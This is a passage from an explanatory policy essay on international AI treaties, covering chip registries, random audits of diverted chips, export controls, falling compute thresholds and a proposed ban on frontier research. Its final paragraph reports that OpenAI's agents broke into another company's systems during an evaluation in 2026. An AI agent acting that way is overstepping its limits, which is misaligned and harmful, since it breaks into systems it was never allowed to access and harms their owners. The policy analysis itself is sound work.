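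One reply is to prepare the later stages before anyone agrees to them. Scher and colleagues drafted a complete treaty so that governments would have a text ready if a crisis changed their minds. Their draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body change thresholds for 30 days without waiting for a vote. Cass-Beggs and colleagues similarly want governments to adopt a rough safety protocol soon and improve it later.

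Diplomats can finish the text of an agreement in months if their leaders are frightened enough, but engineers need years to design controls, build them into a new generation of chips and replace the old ones. The case for starting early is therefore strongest for chip registries and research on verification, whatever happens in the negotiations.

### If countries cheat

If nobody can check whether countries are keeping to a limit, those that do are at a disadvantage to those that cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspections, and the Soviet Union, a member, went on to run a huge secret weapons programme. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against adding inspections because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have the same worry about inspections of their data centres.

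Belfield answers that a frontier training run needs so many chips that random checks would probably expose a diversion. As an invented example, suppose a registry lists ten million chips and a government has secretly moved 100,000 of them, or 1 percent. If auditors ask to see 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

If the government has moved only 1,000 chips, the same check has a 3 percent chance of success, and auditors would have to inspect about 30,000 chips to bring that chance back to 95 percent. Under Belfield's threshold, failing to detect them hardly matters, because a thousand H100s would need about three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Under the limit of 10²⁴, the same chips could complete a banned run in twelve days. The stricter limit is safer in principle but needs much more intrusive verification, which is why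 Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site from the beginning.

Random checks also work only on chips in the registry, so they can't reveal smuggled chips or chips from a factory that never reported them. For these, governments would still need satellites, informers and spies, as they did in arms control before the Soviet Union accepted inspections.

### If denying chips drives rivals away

The World Internet Conference argues that export controls haven't stopped AI from spreading and may damage the technological lead of the countries that impose them. If the controls also make China self-sufficient in chips, threatening to withhold American chips will no longer work. Countries that import many chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent a system that divides the world as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

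Belfield replies that the controls exist anyway, and that under the chip agreement a country could at least regain access to chips by accepting the agency's safeguards. This is a fair answer for countries that buy chips and have no frontier developers to protect. China is less likely to accept, because its certificate would come from an agency made up of American allies and designed without China. The superintelligence treaty avoids this problem by giving China equal authority from the start and denying chips only to countries outside the treaty.

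### If compute stops tracking capability

Belfield concedes that the plan becomes much less attractive if large models stop depending on ever more computing power. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A single invention can also reduce the required computation suddenly, as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, did by about sevenfold. Newer models can also improve their answers by running longer on each question after training, which a limit on training doesn't count.

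A regulator can tolerate this if the threshold only decides which models to test. It can lower the threshold, or also test models that perform surprisingly well. Belfield expects the threshold to rise instead so that it continues to affect only a few companies, but that would let through models that would have counted as dangerous a few years earlier.

A ban has to work before training starts, so it can't wait for test results. Scher and colleagues therefore add the ban on research. They expect it to be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, and as AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know about any secret project and be able to report it.

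The treaty also lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues thought this was acceptable in late 2025, but warned that once someone had trained a model capable of catastrophic harm, governments would have to control its use as well. Models have become much more capable since then, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. A treaty negotiated now would probably need rules for running the most capable existing models, and inspectors would have to check what a data centre's chips were doing every day, not just whether they were training new models.
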